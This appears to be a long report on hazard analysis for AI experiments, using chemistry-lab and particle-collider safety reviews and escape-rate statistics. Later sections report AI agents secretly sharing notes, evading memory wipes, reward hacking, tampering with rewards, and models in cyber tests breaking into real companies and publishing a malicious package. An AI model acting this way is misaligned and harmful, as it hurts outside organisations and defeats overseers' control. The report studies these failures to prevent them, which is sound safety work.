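The team also has to set the boundary of its analysis widely enough. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, warns that an analysis "is only valid inside the frame it draws". If reviewers consider only the sandbox and the company's own network, they may overlook harm to an outside firm such as Hugging Face.

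### Trials of these methods on AI

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI, mostly to how companies use models internally rather than to training runs or evaluations. Mylius applied it to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for research without knowing whether the agent can be trusted. The loss to prevent was the agent sending the company's confidential code to outsiders. Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent at a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They combined STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in written policies and one for studying how ordinary variations in people's work add up.

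Both studies found serious problems with shutting down AI systems. In one of Mylius's scenarios, staff detect an attempt to send out code but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish important research, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. In a scenario from Carlucci and colleagues, an agent does harm before the order to shut it down comes, because approval is slow or the warning arrives late. They also found that the published frameworks named someone who could expand a model's use but no one who could pause or restrict it.

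Mylius also considered an agent whose memory the company wipes between tasks, and which gets around this by leaving itself information in ordinary files. Mylius published this scenario in 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI's agents began leaving notes on a shared server. OpenAI's agents were reading one another's notes, whereas Mylius imagined one agent helping itself. Still, anyone who had taken the scenario seriously would have had a reason to check what was left on shared systems after a run. This is the best sign so far that STPA can identify a relevant AI hazard in advance, although an analysis that lists many hazards is likely to get some of them right.

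Carlucci and colleagues also described how good controls can weaken over time. Staff grant more exceptions to the rules, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more work with the same number of people. Each change may be reasonable, but all of them reduce protection. A new model can cause a similar loss of protection immediately if the monitoring was designed for the previous one. This is a particular risk for experiments because researchers change models often.

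Neither study tested its findings at a real company. Mylius received comments from several experts, including John Thomas, co-author of the standard handbook on STPA. Mylius acknowledged that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm their findings, and noted that different analysts could reach different results from the same documents. They discarded two of their own ideas, one because it was unrealistic given the controls they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

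A third study has an even more important limitation for experimental work. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to help analysts think of ways people could lose control of an AI system. They tried the prompts on an invented example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. They say their work doesn't yet fully cover groups of agents, which were central to the July attack, or systems that modify their own training.

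The best practical evidence comes from outside AI. Mylius describes a Google pilot in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, using STPA to look for reliability problems in a service. Google reported that they found defects, and that identifying these at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be a good return on the effort, but the claim comes from Google, and it is easier to say that an analysis would have prevented an incident once you know what caused it.

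These trials show that the methods can reveal problems that testing a model on its own would miss, particularly problems with authority and delay. None of the trials compared STPA with a good what-if session, so they don't show that STPA finds more.

AI labs will also be tempted to let a model do the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest accident scenarios, and warned that this could skew which ones they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes applying STPA to AI tools for hazard analysis. The hazards included a tool issuing a report before anyone had resolved its errors, and someone tampering with the description of a system to steer the result. A further problem arises if the assistant is a copy of the model under test, as Sol was when METR used it to analyse the July transcripts.

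People can at least check how well they would find hazards without automated assistance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests a 90-minute exercise for this, adapted from HAZOP. Participants work unaided through guide words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed", looking for objections that aren't already on record. If a reviewer finds nothing to add, the plan may be excellent, or the reviewer may not understand it.

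### Chemistry's lighter rules for laboratories

Chemistry also developed strict hazard reviews for production before it had comparable ones for research. OSHA requires chemical plants to carry out a hazard analysis and accepts what-if analysis, HAZOP and FMEA, among other methods. Research laboratories have a different OSHA standard, from 1990. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, compared the two settings after an explosion at a university in Texas.

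OSHA had good reasons to write separate rules for laboratories, according to CSB's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*. Laboratory staff use many chemicals in small amounts and often change their procedures, so OSHA let each employer write its own safety plan. But the laboratory standard focuses on chemicals that harm people through exposure, such as poisons and carcinogens. It covers explosives only as a training topic and doesn't require anyone to evaluate the hazard of an explosion.

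Texas Tech University based its safety plan on this standard voluntarily, because Texas had not extended workplace safety rules to employees of public universities. Under the plan, the professors who led research were responsible for identifying the hazards of chemicals made in their laboratories. Nobody trained them to do this or checked that they had done it before work began.

In 2010, a research group at the university was making and testing new explosive compounds for a project on detecting explosives, funded by the Department of Homeland Security. The funding agreements required advance approval for research on people, animals or recombinant DNA, but not for work with explosives.

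The CSB reported that the two professors in charge believed they had set a limit of 100 milligrams per compound. They told some students and assumed those students would tell the others. None of the students interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They thought they should use "very small amounts", which they took to mean about 200 to 300 milligrams.

Two graduate students needed enough of one compound for several tests and worried that separate batches would differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once, roughly 100 times the limit. They didn't consult the professors, and no written rule required them to. In earlier work, small amounts of the compound had not exploded on impact when wet with water or hexane (a solvent), so the students assumed that wetting would also make the larger amount safe.

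On 7 January, the senior student put about half of the compound in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the clumps. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back to stir the compound once more without putting them back on. It detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

Any of the methods above could have raised the obvious question, "What if we make 100 times as much?" The HAZOP guide word "more", for example, prompts it. To answer it, a chemist would have had to find out whether hexane still worked at that scale. AI researchers similarly assume that small-scale results will hold at a larger scale if they see no escape attempts in a few runs and then start tens of thousands.

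The group had also missed two earlier warnings, about three years before the explosion. In one, a reaction began giving off nitrogen with loud bangs. The student running it took it out of its ice bath at another student's suggestion. This made the banging worse, and she fled. According to what the CSB heard, the group concluded that students shouldn't leave the scene, because emergency responders may need information from them.

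In the other case, a student confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor discovered this at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into smaller, safer quantities. The student who was later injured saw this, but nobody reported it outside the research groups or set a written limit in response.

After the explosion, a review board for the whole project recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, an amount that could injure someone but not permanently. Texas Tech's professors chose 50 milligrams, and this time a university committee recorded the decision. Work with explosive materials stopped for about four months at Texas Tech and for up to ten months at other universities in the project, far longer than the few hours that a hazard analysis would have taken.

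### From plants to laboratories, and to AI

The CSB found no comprehensive guidance on hazard evaluation for research laboratories. Chemical companies had a 550-page manual with 12 methods and worked examples, but much of it assumed a plant that makes a few products under fairly stable conditions. Its advice on choosing a method is still useful. It recommends what-if analysis for research and development and advises against HAZOP at that stage. It recommends HAZOP for operating a pilot plant and for routine production, when engineers have a more settled process to examine.

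The distinction isn't absolute, since the CSB describes one academic laboratory that taught its researchers to carry out HAZOP studies themselves. But it makes sense to match the method to how settled the work is, and AI labs could do this within a single experiment. The model and tasks may change every day, while the sandbox, the shared servers and the procedure for stopping a run usually change more slowly. A lab could apply HAZOP or STPA to the slower-changing parts, update the analysis whenever they change, and hold a short what-if session for each new experiment.

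Lu similarly proposes that teams reuse evidence about infrastructure that someone has already checked thoroughly and concentrate on what has changed. Researchers still have to work out which findings they can safely reuse, since a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's.

In 2011, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance for research laboratories. In 2015, the society published *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories*, which explains several methods, including what-if analysis and checklists.

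It is less clear how many laboratories use the guidance. Texas Tech, at least, revised its safety plan and training, and the CSB accepted these changes in June 2015, according to its *Status Change Summary* (2015). But Texas Tech was under unusual scrutiny after a serious accident, and a revised plan doesn't show how often researchers there analyse an experiment before they begin.

AI developers could make the same mistake as the universities if they borrow safety methods only for finished products. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most work on AI safety cases focuses on whether a model is safe to deploy and covers hazards during development much less. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because they pass their final tests.

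### A hazard table for the 90,000 runs

For the invented cyber evaluation, a small team could combine a what-if session with a few HAZOP guide words and STPA's questions about stopping. The result might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing barrier | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run reaches a computer outside the sandbox | A network setting is wrong, or the model takes over a server it is allowed to use | The model attacks a real organisation | The sandbox should have no internet access | If the model controlled every server it can use, what would still contain it? |
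| Runs exchange messages or files | The sandboxes share storage or another service | Agents pool their methods and become more capable than earlier tests suggested | Each run has its own sandbox | What do the sandboxes share, and what stays there after a run ends? |
| The model keeps working on a task it can't solve | The task is broken or impossible | The model looks for routes outside the task | None in the plan | How can the model report a broken task, and when does its time run out? |
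| The model is much better at hacking than expected | Earlier tests were too small or used a weaker checkpoint | The containment is too weak | The committee examines the first 1,000 runs before allowing the rest | What results would prevent the other 89,000 runs from starting? |
| An alert doesn't lead to a stop | On-call staff mistake an escape for normal test activity, or lack the authority to act | An attack continues for hours | Alerts go to on-call staff | Who can stop every run without asking anyone else? |
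| The outside tester's set-up differs from the approved one | The tester changes its servers after approval | A model without safeguards runs behind weaker barriers | The tester reviews its own part | Who checks the tester's set-up after a change? |

The "existing barrier" column is the easiest to fill in badly. "Sandbox" would be too vague an entry because it doesn't specify which protections are in place. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) lists four functions: isolating a system, monitoring it, intervening and preserving evidence. A sandbox that isolates the model well might still give staff no quick way to intervene. The barriers also need to be independent. If the monitoring relies on a server that the model could take over, one failure could disable both the isolation and the monitoring meant to detect the failure.

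The list of causes will never be complete, because the model might find a route that nobody on the team imagined. The first open question therefore doesn't depend on the route. If the answer is "nothing", the team has found a serious hazard, even if it can't say how the model would gain control of the server.

The missing barrier in the third row is the easiest problem to fix before the run. If the team decides against a time limit and a way to report broken tasks, the committee should ask why before approving the experiment.

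## Judging hazards that are new or rare

The committee wants to see early results before it allows all 90,000 runs of the invented cyber evaluation. Suppose the team does a pilot of 500 runs, and the model never gets out of its sandbox. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out hundreds of escapes in the full evaluation.

### What a clean trial proves

Let p be the chance of an escape in any one run. If the runs don't affect one another, the chance that all n of them stay clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one escape is:

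1 − (1 − p)^n

A very small risk per run can become substantial over many runs. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape over 90,000 runs is 8.6%.

The team doesn't know p, the chance of an escape in each trial, but it can calculate an upper limit from a pilot of n trials with no escapes. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would leave less than a 5% chance of seeing no escapes. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the limit, which is about 3/n when n is above 30. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

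| Clean runs so far | Highest plausible rate per run | Escapes to expect in 90,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 540 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 270 |
| 90,000 | 0.0033% | 3 |
| 27 million | 0.000011% | 0.01 |

The last row gives the number of runs the team would need in order to show, by trials alone, that the whole evaluation has less than a 1% chance of an escape. That is 300 times as many runs as the evaluation itself, and any of them could go wrong.

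The 540 escapes are a ceiling, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such ceilings out of caution can backfire when people carry them into later calculations or decisions. It recommends using all the available information and being open about what that information is. A reviewer might know, for example, that a similar model stayed inside the same sandbox for 100,000 runs. That is a good reason to expect far fewer than 540 escapes, provided the reviewer also explains how similar the two models are.

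Real escapes can be rare enough for a pilot to miss. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a 500-run pilot would have no escapes about 98% of the time, but 90,000 runs would produce about four. The rate doesn't apply directly to other evaluations, because it depended on the models and on one outside tester's mistake.

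A run may also look clean because nobody has checked it properly, so a pilot's record is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, but the company found it only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted a review.

### When one run affects another

The formula assumes that each run is separate, which may be false even if every run has its own sandbox. Four of Anthropic's six runs affected the same organisation. At OpenAI, about 700 agents joined a single attack.

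A pilot with many runs may still provide little evidence about equipment that the runs share. If 500 runs use the same package server with the same settings, the pilot tests only one server configuration, even though it tests the model 500 times. If an engineer later changes a setting, much of the evidence from the pilot no longer applies.

Shared equipment also changes the kind of accident to expect. Two evaluations of 90,000 runs could each have an average escape rate of one in a million per run. In the first, the runs are independent, so there is an 8.6% chance of at least one escape, probably affecting a single run. In the second, the only danger is a one-in-a-million chance that a shared server fails and releases every run at once. The average number of escapes is 0.09 in both, so a committee that saw only the average couldn't distinguish a fairly likely small accident from a very unlikely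 huge one.

Communication causes a different problem because it can raise the escape rate as the number of agents grows. Only one agent has to discover a way out if the rest can read about it, as they could on the message board in July. The pilot's 500 agents form about 125,000 possible pairs, and the full evaluation's 90,000 form about 4 billion, so 180 times as many runs produce more than 32,000 times as many pairs. Most of those pairs won't run at the same time, but an agent can still read a note that an earlier one left on a server.

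The rate can also change during training because the model changes. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one training run that contributed to its research model. A first week without incidents may therefore be weak evidence that the third week will have none.

The reviewers should confirm that the runs are separate before they use the formula. If the runs share storage or a server that the model could write to, it is safer to count the whole batch as one trial.

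### Igniting the atmosphere

Some hazards are too dangerous to test even once. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere.

They compared the energy that reactions between nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Three of the project's scientists, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, wrote up the calculations in a 1946 report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's main finding, that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature.

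The three scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger where they lacked data. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen reacted much more readily than it probably did. This made their conclusion more convincing, because most errors in the assumptions would have meant that the real danger was smaller than they had calculated. They still asked for further work, since the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They noted that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

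The physicists had done enough of the calculations to satisfy themselves before the first test in July 1945, but the formal report came a year later, so outsiders could not have used it to check the reasoning before the explosion.

The report gave no probability of disaster. But in 1959 an interviewer reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had been prepared to stop the tests if the chance was above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the project, who suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe also thought it was far too large. Compton had a sound physical argument and didn't need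 the number. A committee that insists on a probability may be given one that has no meaningful calculation behind it.

### Two particle colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes atomic nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek replied to public concerns that the machine might create black holes. He dismissed that idea, then mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unfamiliar kind of matter. He thought a disaster was implausible, but journalists began asking whether a strangelet could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter.

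The laboratory's director commissioned a review from four physicists, including Wilczek. The revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster to occur. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, the lumps would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make such lumps. Jaffe and colleagues gave reasons to doubt each condition and thought that theory alone excluded a disaster.

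They also used evidence from the Moon, which cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. From this they calculated upper bounds on the chance of a disaster over the collider's ten-year life, ranging from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000 depending on which collisions they compared. When they counted only collisions at the collider's own energies and with nuclei as heavy as gold, the Moon's survival gave no useful bound. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz looked at exploding stars instead, arrived at 1 in 50 million, and concluded that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

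The more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva had its own review. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that cosmic rays striking Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates will usually fly off at high speed, whereas something created in a collider could be moving slowly enough to stay on Earth.

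Ellis and colleagues gave three arguments that tiny black holes would be harmless, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Theory predicts that any tiny black hole would decay almost immediately. If that is wrong, most of them would have an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, with no visible harm. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have trapped them, and those stars still exist.

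### Kent's criticism and the replies

Kent objected to how physicists had used the bounds from the Moon and the stars, though he didn't dispute the theory. A bound gives the range of risks that the evidence fails to exclude. It isn't an estimate, and the real risk may be zero. But if a laboratory offers a bound as sufficient reassurance, Kent thinks people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were equal to the bound.

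With about 6 billion people alive at the time, a 1-in-50-million chance of destroying the Earth meant 120 expected deaths, and a 1-in-100,000 chance meant 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. He compared the bounds with British limits on radiation from nuclear waste and concluded that a consistent limit on the risk of global catastrophe would be far below one in a million billion per year.

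The first version of the RHIC review described some bounds, including one of roughly 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Jaffe and colleagues removed this language after Kent objected. But Kent believed the government had authorised the collider based partly on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek authorisation again.

In 2015, Kent pointed out that the physicists had calculated their bounds from a rate that would average one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. By the 5% standard that surgeons use in the rule of three, the bounds should be about three times as high.

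Jaffe and colleagues replied in their revised review that the bounds were never central to their case. They declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and argued that no limit is possible if critics may assume "arbitrarily poor physics". Dar and colleagues similarly pointed out that someone can always invent a special hypothesis to defeat a safety argument. De Rújula, who led the panel for CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, reportedly called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

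De Rújula's response is the weakest, because multiplying a probability by the size of the loss is an ordinary step in risk analysis. Jaffe and colleagues give a better answer, which is that a loose bound from the Moon doesn't make a disaster more likely if well-tested theory rules one out. The whole case then depends on the theory and on how the physicists used it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

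Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's probability applies only if the expert's argument is sound. Call the disaster X and a sound argument A. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1-in-100 chance of disaster. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall chance of disaster, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 10,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result.

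A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make errors in 1–2% of doses, even though they know a mistake could kill a patient. The designers of the nuclear bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 also knew the stakes, but they overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium to the explosion. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a fisherman.

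The collider reviews had problems too. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument from survival. If collisions destroyed planets, the only people left to study the question would be on planets that had survived by chance. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a very low risk. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes.

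An extremely small probability estimate is hard to take literally. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the LHC review, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to support a figure that small.

The hardest number to choose is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 in their example, which gives a total of one in a million. For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The chance of disaster if the safety case were flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought was too bold to assume without further argument.

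Physicists can reasonably disagree about how much an error in a safety argument should change the estimated risk. A flaw in a proof that strangelets are harmless does not create strangelets, and Jaffe and colleagues made much the same point about attacks on their lunar bounds. If a disaster seemed extremely unlikely before the safety report was written, it may still seem so after someone finds a mistake in the report. Independent arguments also help, which is why the layers in the LHC review are valuable.

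This defence is much weaker for a hacking test. Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-million chance that the model escapes during the evaluation, assuming they have set up the sandbox correctly. If there is a 1% chance that they haven't, and a 50% chance that the model would then find the opening, the overall risk is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the engineers' figure. The 50% is invented, but the events of 2026 make it much easier to defend than any similar figure for strangelets. Checking the configuration would reduce this risk far more than refining the calculation.

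### Could speculation block all research?

If a tiny chance of a flaw is enough to cause concern, almost any experiment could look dangerous. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove won't destroy the world. They argue that because no plausible mechanism links dropping the pencil to a disaster, not dropping it is just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out.

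Kent considers the complaint that strict limits would stop collider experiments and much else. He accepts that caution might delay or prevent some interesting research, but sees no evidence that progress would become impossible. He also rejects the idea that a new risk is acceptable merely because a natural one, such as an asteroid impact, is larger. Similarly, if an AI lab's stray agent breaks into a firm, that firm has suffered an extra break-in that the lab could have prevented, even if one agent adds little to the hacking that criminals already do.

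*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses the same objection for AI and replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Those probabilities come from expert judgement, and people dispute them. The paper argues more broadly that risk managers often have only imprecise, contested estimates and must still choose when doing nothing is one of the options.

Asking critics for a mechanism is a sensible first test. A critic who can describe how an experiment would cause harm deserves an answer, but a bare claim that something might happen doesn't justify months of review. The questions about nitrogen and strangelets would have passed this test, and concerns about a hacking model with a shared server pass it easily. However, the test can miss hazards whose mechanism is still unknown. Lord Kelvin badly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay,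 and more questioning would not have revealed it.

### Deciding without a credible number

If a committee can't get a trustworthy probability, it can start with the worst case. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did this when they studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. For a hacking test, reviewers can assume that the model has escaped and ask how much harm it could do with the credentials, network access and time available. This sets an upper limit on the damage, which they can lower by removing credentials or running fewer agents. Jaffe and colleagues are right that worst-case thinking has no natural end, so reviewers should assume only what a capable model could plausibly do.

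The committee can also increase the scale in stages, as test pilots do with a new aircraft. Kent suggested a tentative programme of experiments before RHIC's full run. If runs are independent, the committee can use the rule of three to size the stages. When each stage is no larger than the total number of clean runs before it, the highest plausible rate implies at most about three escapes in that stage. Starting with a pilot of 500 runs, the team would reach 90,000 in nine stages, including the pilot. If the team instead went straight from the pilot to the remaining 89,500 runs, the highest plausible rate would imply about 537 escapes.

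Three escapes could still result in three break-ins. Staging also does little good if the team starts the next stage before reading the results of the last one. The number of agents running at once should rise gradually too, because running a thousand agents one after another won't show how they behave together.

Experiments are safer to learn from when the team can undo any damage, for example by discarding a checkpoint or resetting a practice server filled with fake data. These experiments should come before any that could cause permanent damage, such as the theft of another company's private files, and the team should be reluctant to move on while it has unexplained results.

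Outside critics found problems in the collider safety reviews. Kent got the RHIC reviewers to withdraw a misleading claim, and Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap that the reviewers had missed. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 LHC review worked at CERN. That doesn't make their physics wrong, but Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to take part well in advance, and wanted everyone to agree on an acceptable level of risk before seeing the risk estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest that a blue team try to assess the risk objectively while a red team tries to demonstrate a danger, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work. An AI lab could do this on a small scale by paying an outside engineer to try to show that its sandbox is unsafe.

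The remaining option is to not run the experiment. Kent criticises the attitude that every interesting experiment must go ahead and that risk analysis exists to justify it. Waiting to run a collider experiment mostly delays knowledge that physicists could obtain later. Cancelling a hacking evaluation is more complicated, because the company might then release the model without knowing what it can do. If the company can't make the test safe enough to run, it should hold back the release as well.

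## Checking tasks and test environments before the run

An estimate of how often a model might escape is of little use if someone has left the sandbox open, so before each run somebody needs to confirm that the set-up matches what the committee approved. They need to check that the sandbox blocks everything it should, that the model can solve the tasks within the rules, that cheating doesn't earn a high score, and that the instructions state which systems are off limits. The lab also needs to name the people who will do these checks and watch the run.

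Anthropic has published a good deal about what happened when it or its partners missed one of these checks in training or tests.

### Vetting the tasks in a training run

A flawed training task can teach a model to cheat, which is called reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to do this, and no one noticed until late in its training. Anthropic has been building tools to catch reward hacking since then. The tools began as a few classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and grew into the company's automated review of reinforcement learning (RL) environments.

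By spring 2026, this review had fallen behind the supply of new environments, and some of the scoring had already gone wrong. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, partly because the model was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff also discovered that faulty settings had let some runs train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Anthropic tries to prevent this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

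In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments, which it uses to train its main models, for about a month. It introduced a specification for environments and rewards, and asked the people who had built the environments to test and repair them. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and faulty settings. It let them back into training only after staff had repaired and recertified them.

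The 10% figure counts environments, so it doesn't measure how much training the flawed ones affected. One flawed task that a model attempts thousands of times matters more than ten that it rarely sees. The figure may also be too low. Anthropic says that its checks miss some flawed environments, and that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Overloaded reviewers have a reason to dismiss warnings, since upholding one creates more work. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissals, and it could also have a second person check a sample of them.

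Reviewers can often spot cheating by reading what the model wrote while it worked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. In the other 28%, a reviewer would have to notice the cheating from the model's actions or a suspicious score.

Checks for solvability need to allow for tasks that are impossible on purpose. Anthropic includes some of these in training, and the model earns the reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The company trained one version of its Mythos 5 model with a few tasks designed to teach limits of this kind, and another version without them. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and the company chose it, partly because of weak evidence that the tasks made the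 model lazy.

Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a copy of the half-trained model a wider range of these tasks. Researchers scored the copy and the finished Mythos 5 from 1 to 10, where lower is better, for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The copy averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1.

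### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

To see what a model would learn without this screening, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that models had exploited during actual training runs or that reviewers had found open to cheating. Researchers then tested the trained model in simulated situations, where a second language model made up the responses of the computers the trained model tried to use.

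The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems, including some that belonged to other organisations. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the same cyber simulations, neither the model before this training nor any of the several public Anthropic models tested misbehaved to the same degree.

In September, Anthropic reported a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which the model had no honest way to complete its task. A model trained to reward hack attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (uncertainty range about 26% to 52%). Eight ordinary models, including Mythos 5, never attacked it.

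A company could easily overlook a model like this. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that the trained model was no worse than the ordinary one on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, for example, but researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.

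The experiment is good evidence that training on flawed tasks can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a few flawed tasks would do in a normal training mix, because all 80 environments were flawed and most in a normal mix are sound. Anthropic's summary also doesn't mention a comparison model trained for just as long on 80 sound tasks, which would help separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of extra training.

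Another weakness of simulated tests is that a model that decides its surroundings are fake will be correct. The results also depend heavily on the scenario. Mythos 5 had already attacked a real company, but it never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, and a reviewer who had only that result would have cleared it. In another simulation, a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the simulation software pushes models towards bad behaviour.

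Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its real incidents, but it hasn't found a definite cause. Mild biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of the training episodes it examined. This didn't become more common during training, though it probably would have if the rewards were reinforcing it. In about 250 of every million training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that everything was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. Checking that each task could be solved might have prevented some of these episodes.

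### Four incidents in one supplier's tests

Anthropic's four real-world incidents all happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that makes cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them in July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which its original search had missed. In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

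According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic wrote the prompts for the tests it described in July. It blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the machines were online. The table also uses details of the January case from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

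| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally put its own target out of action, then tried eight times to quit and couldn't | Broke into an outside machine and viewed one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | It had trouble reaching its target, a fictional company that shared its name with a real website | Took credentials and data from the real company, and carried on after recognising that it was real |
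| Mythos 5 | It decided that it could reach its target by publishing a software package | Put a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, where 15 outside systems installed it |
| Internal research model | It couldn't reach its target | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped on realising that it was real |

Three of the four incidents began when the model couldn't reach its intended target. Testing the exercises beforehand might have revealed the targets that Opus 4.7 and the research model struggled to reach. The January failure happened during the run, so a check beforehand would have helped only if it had included the command for quitting.

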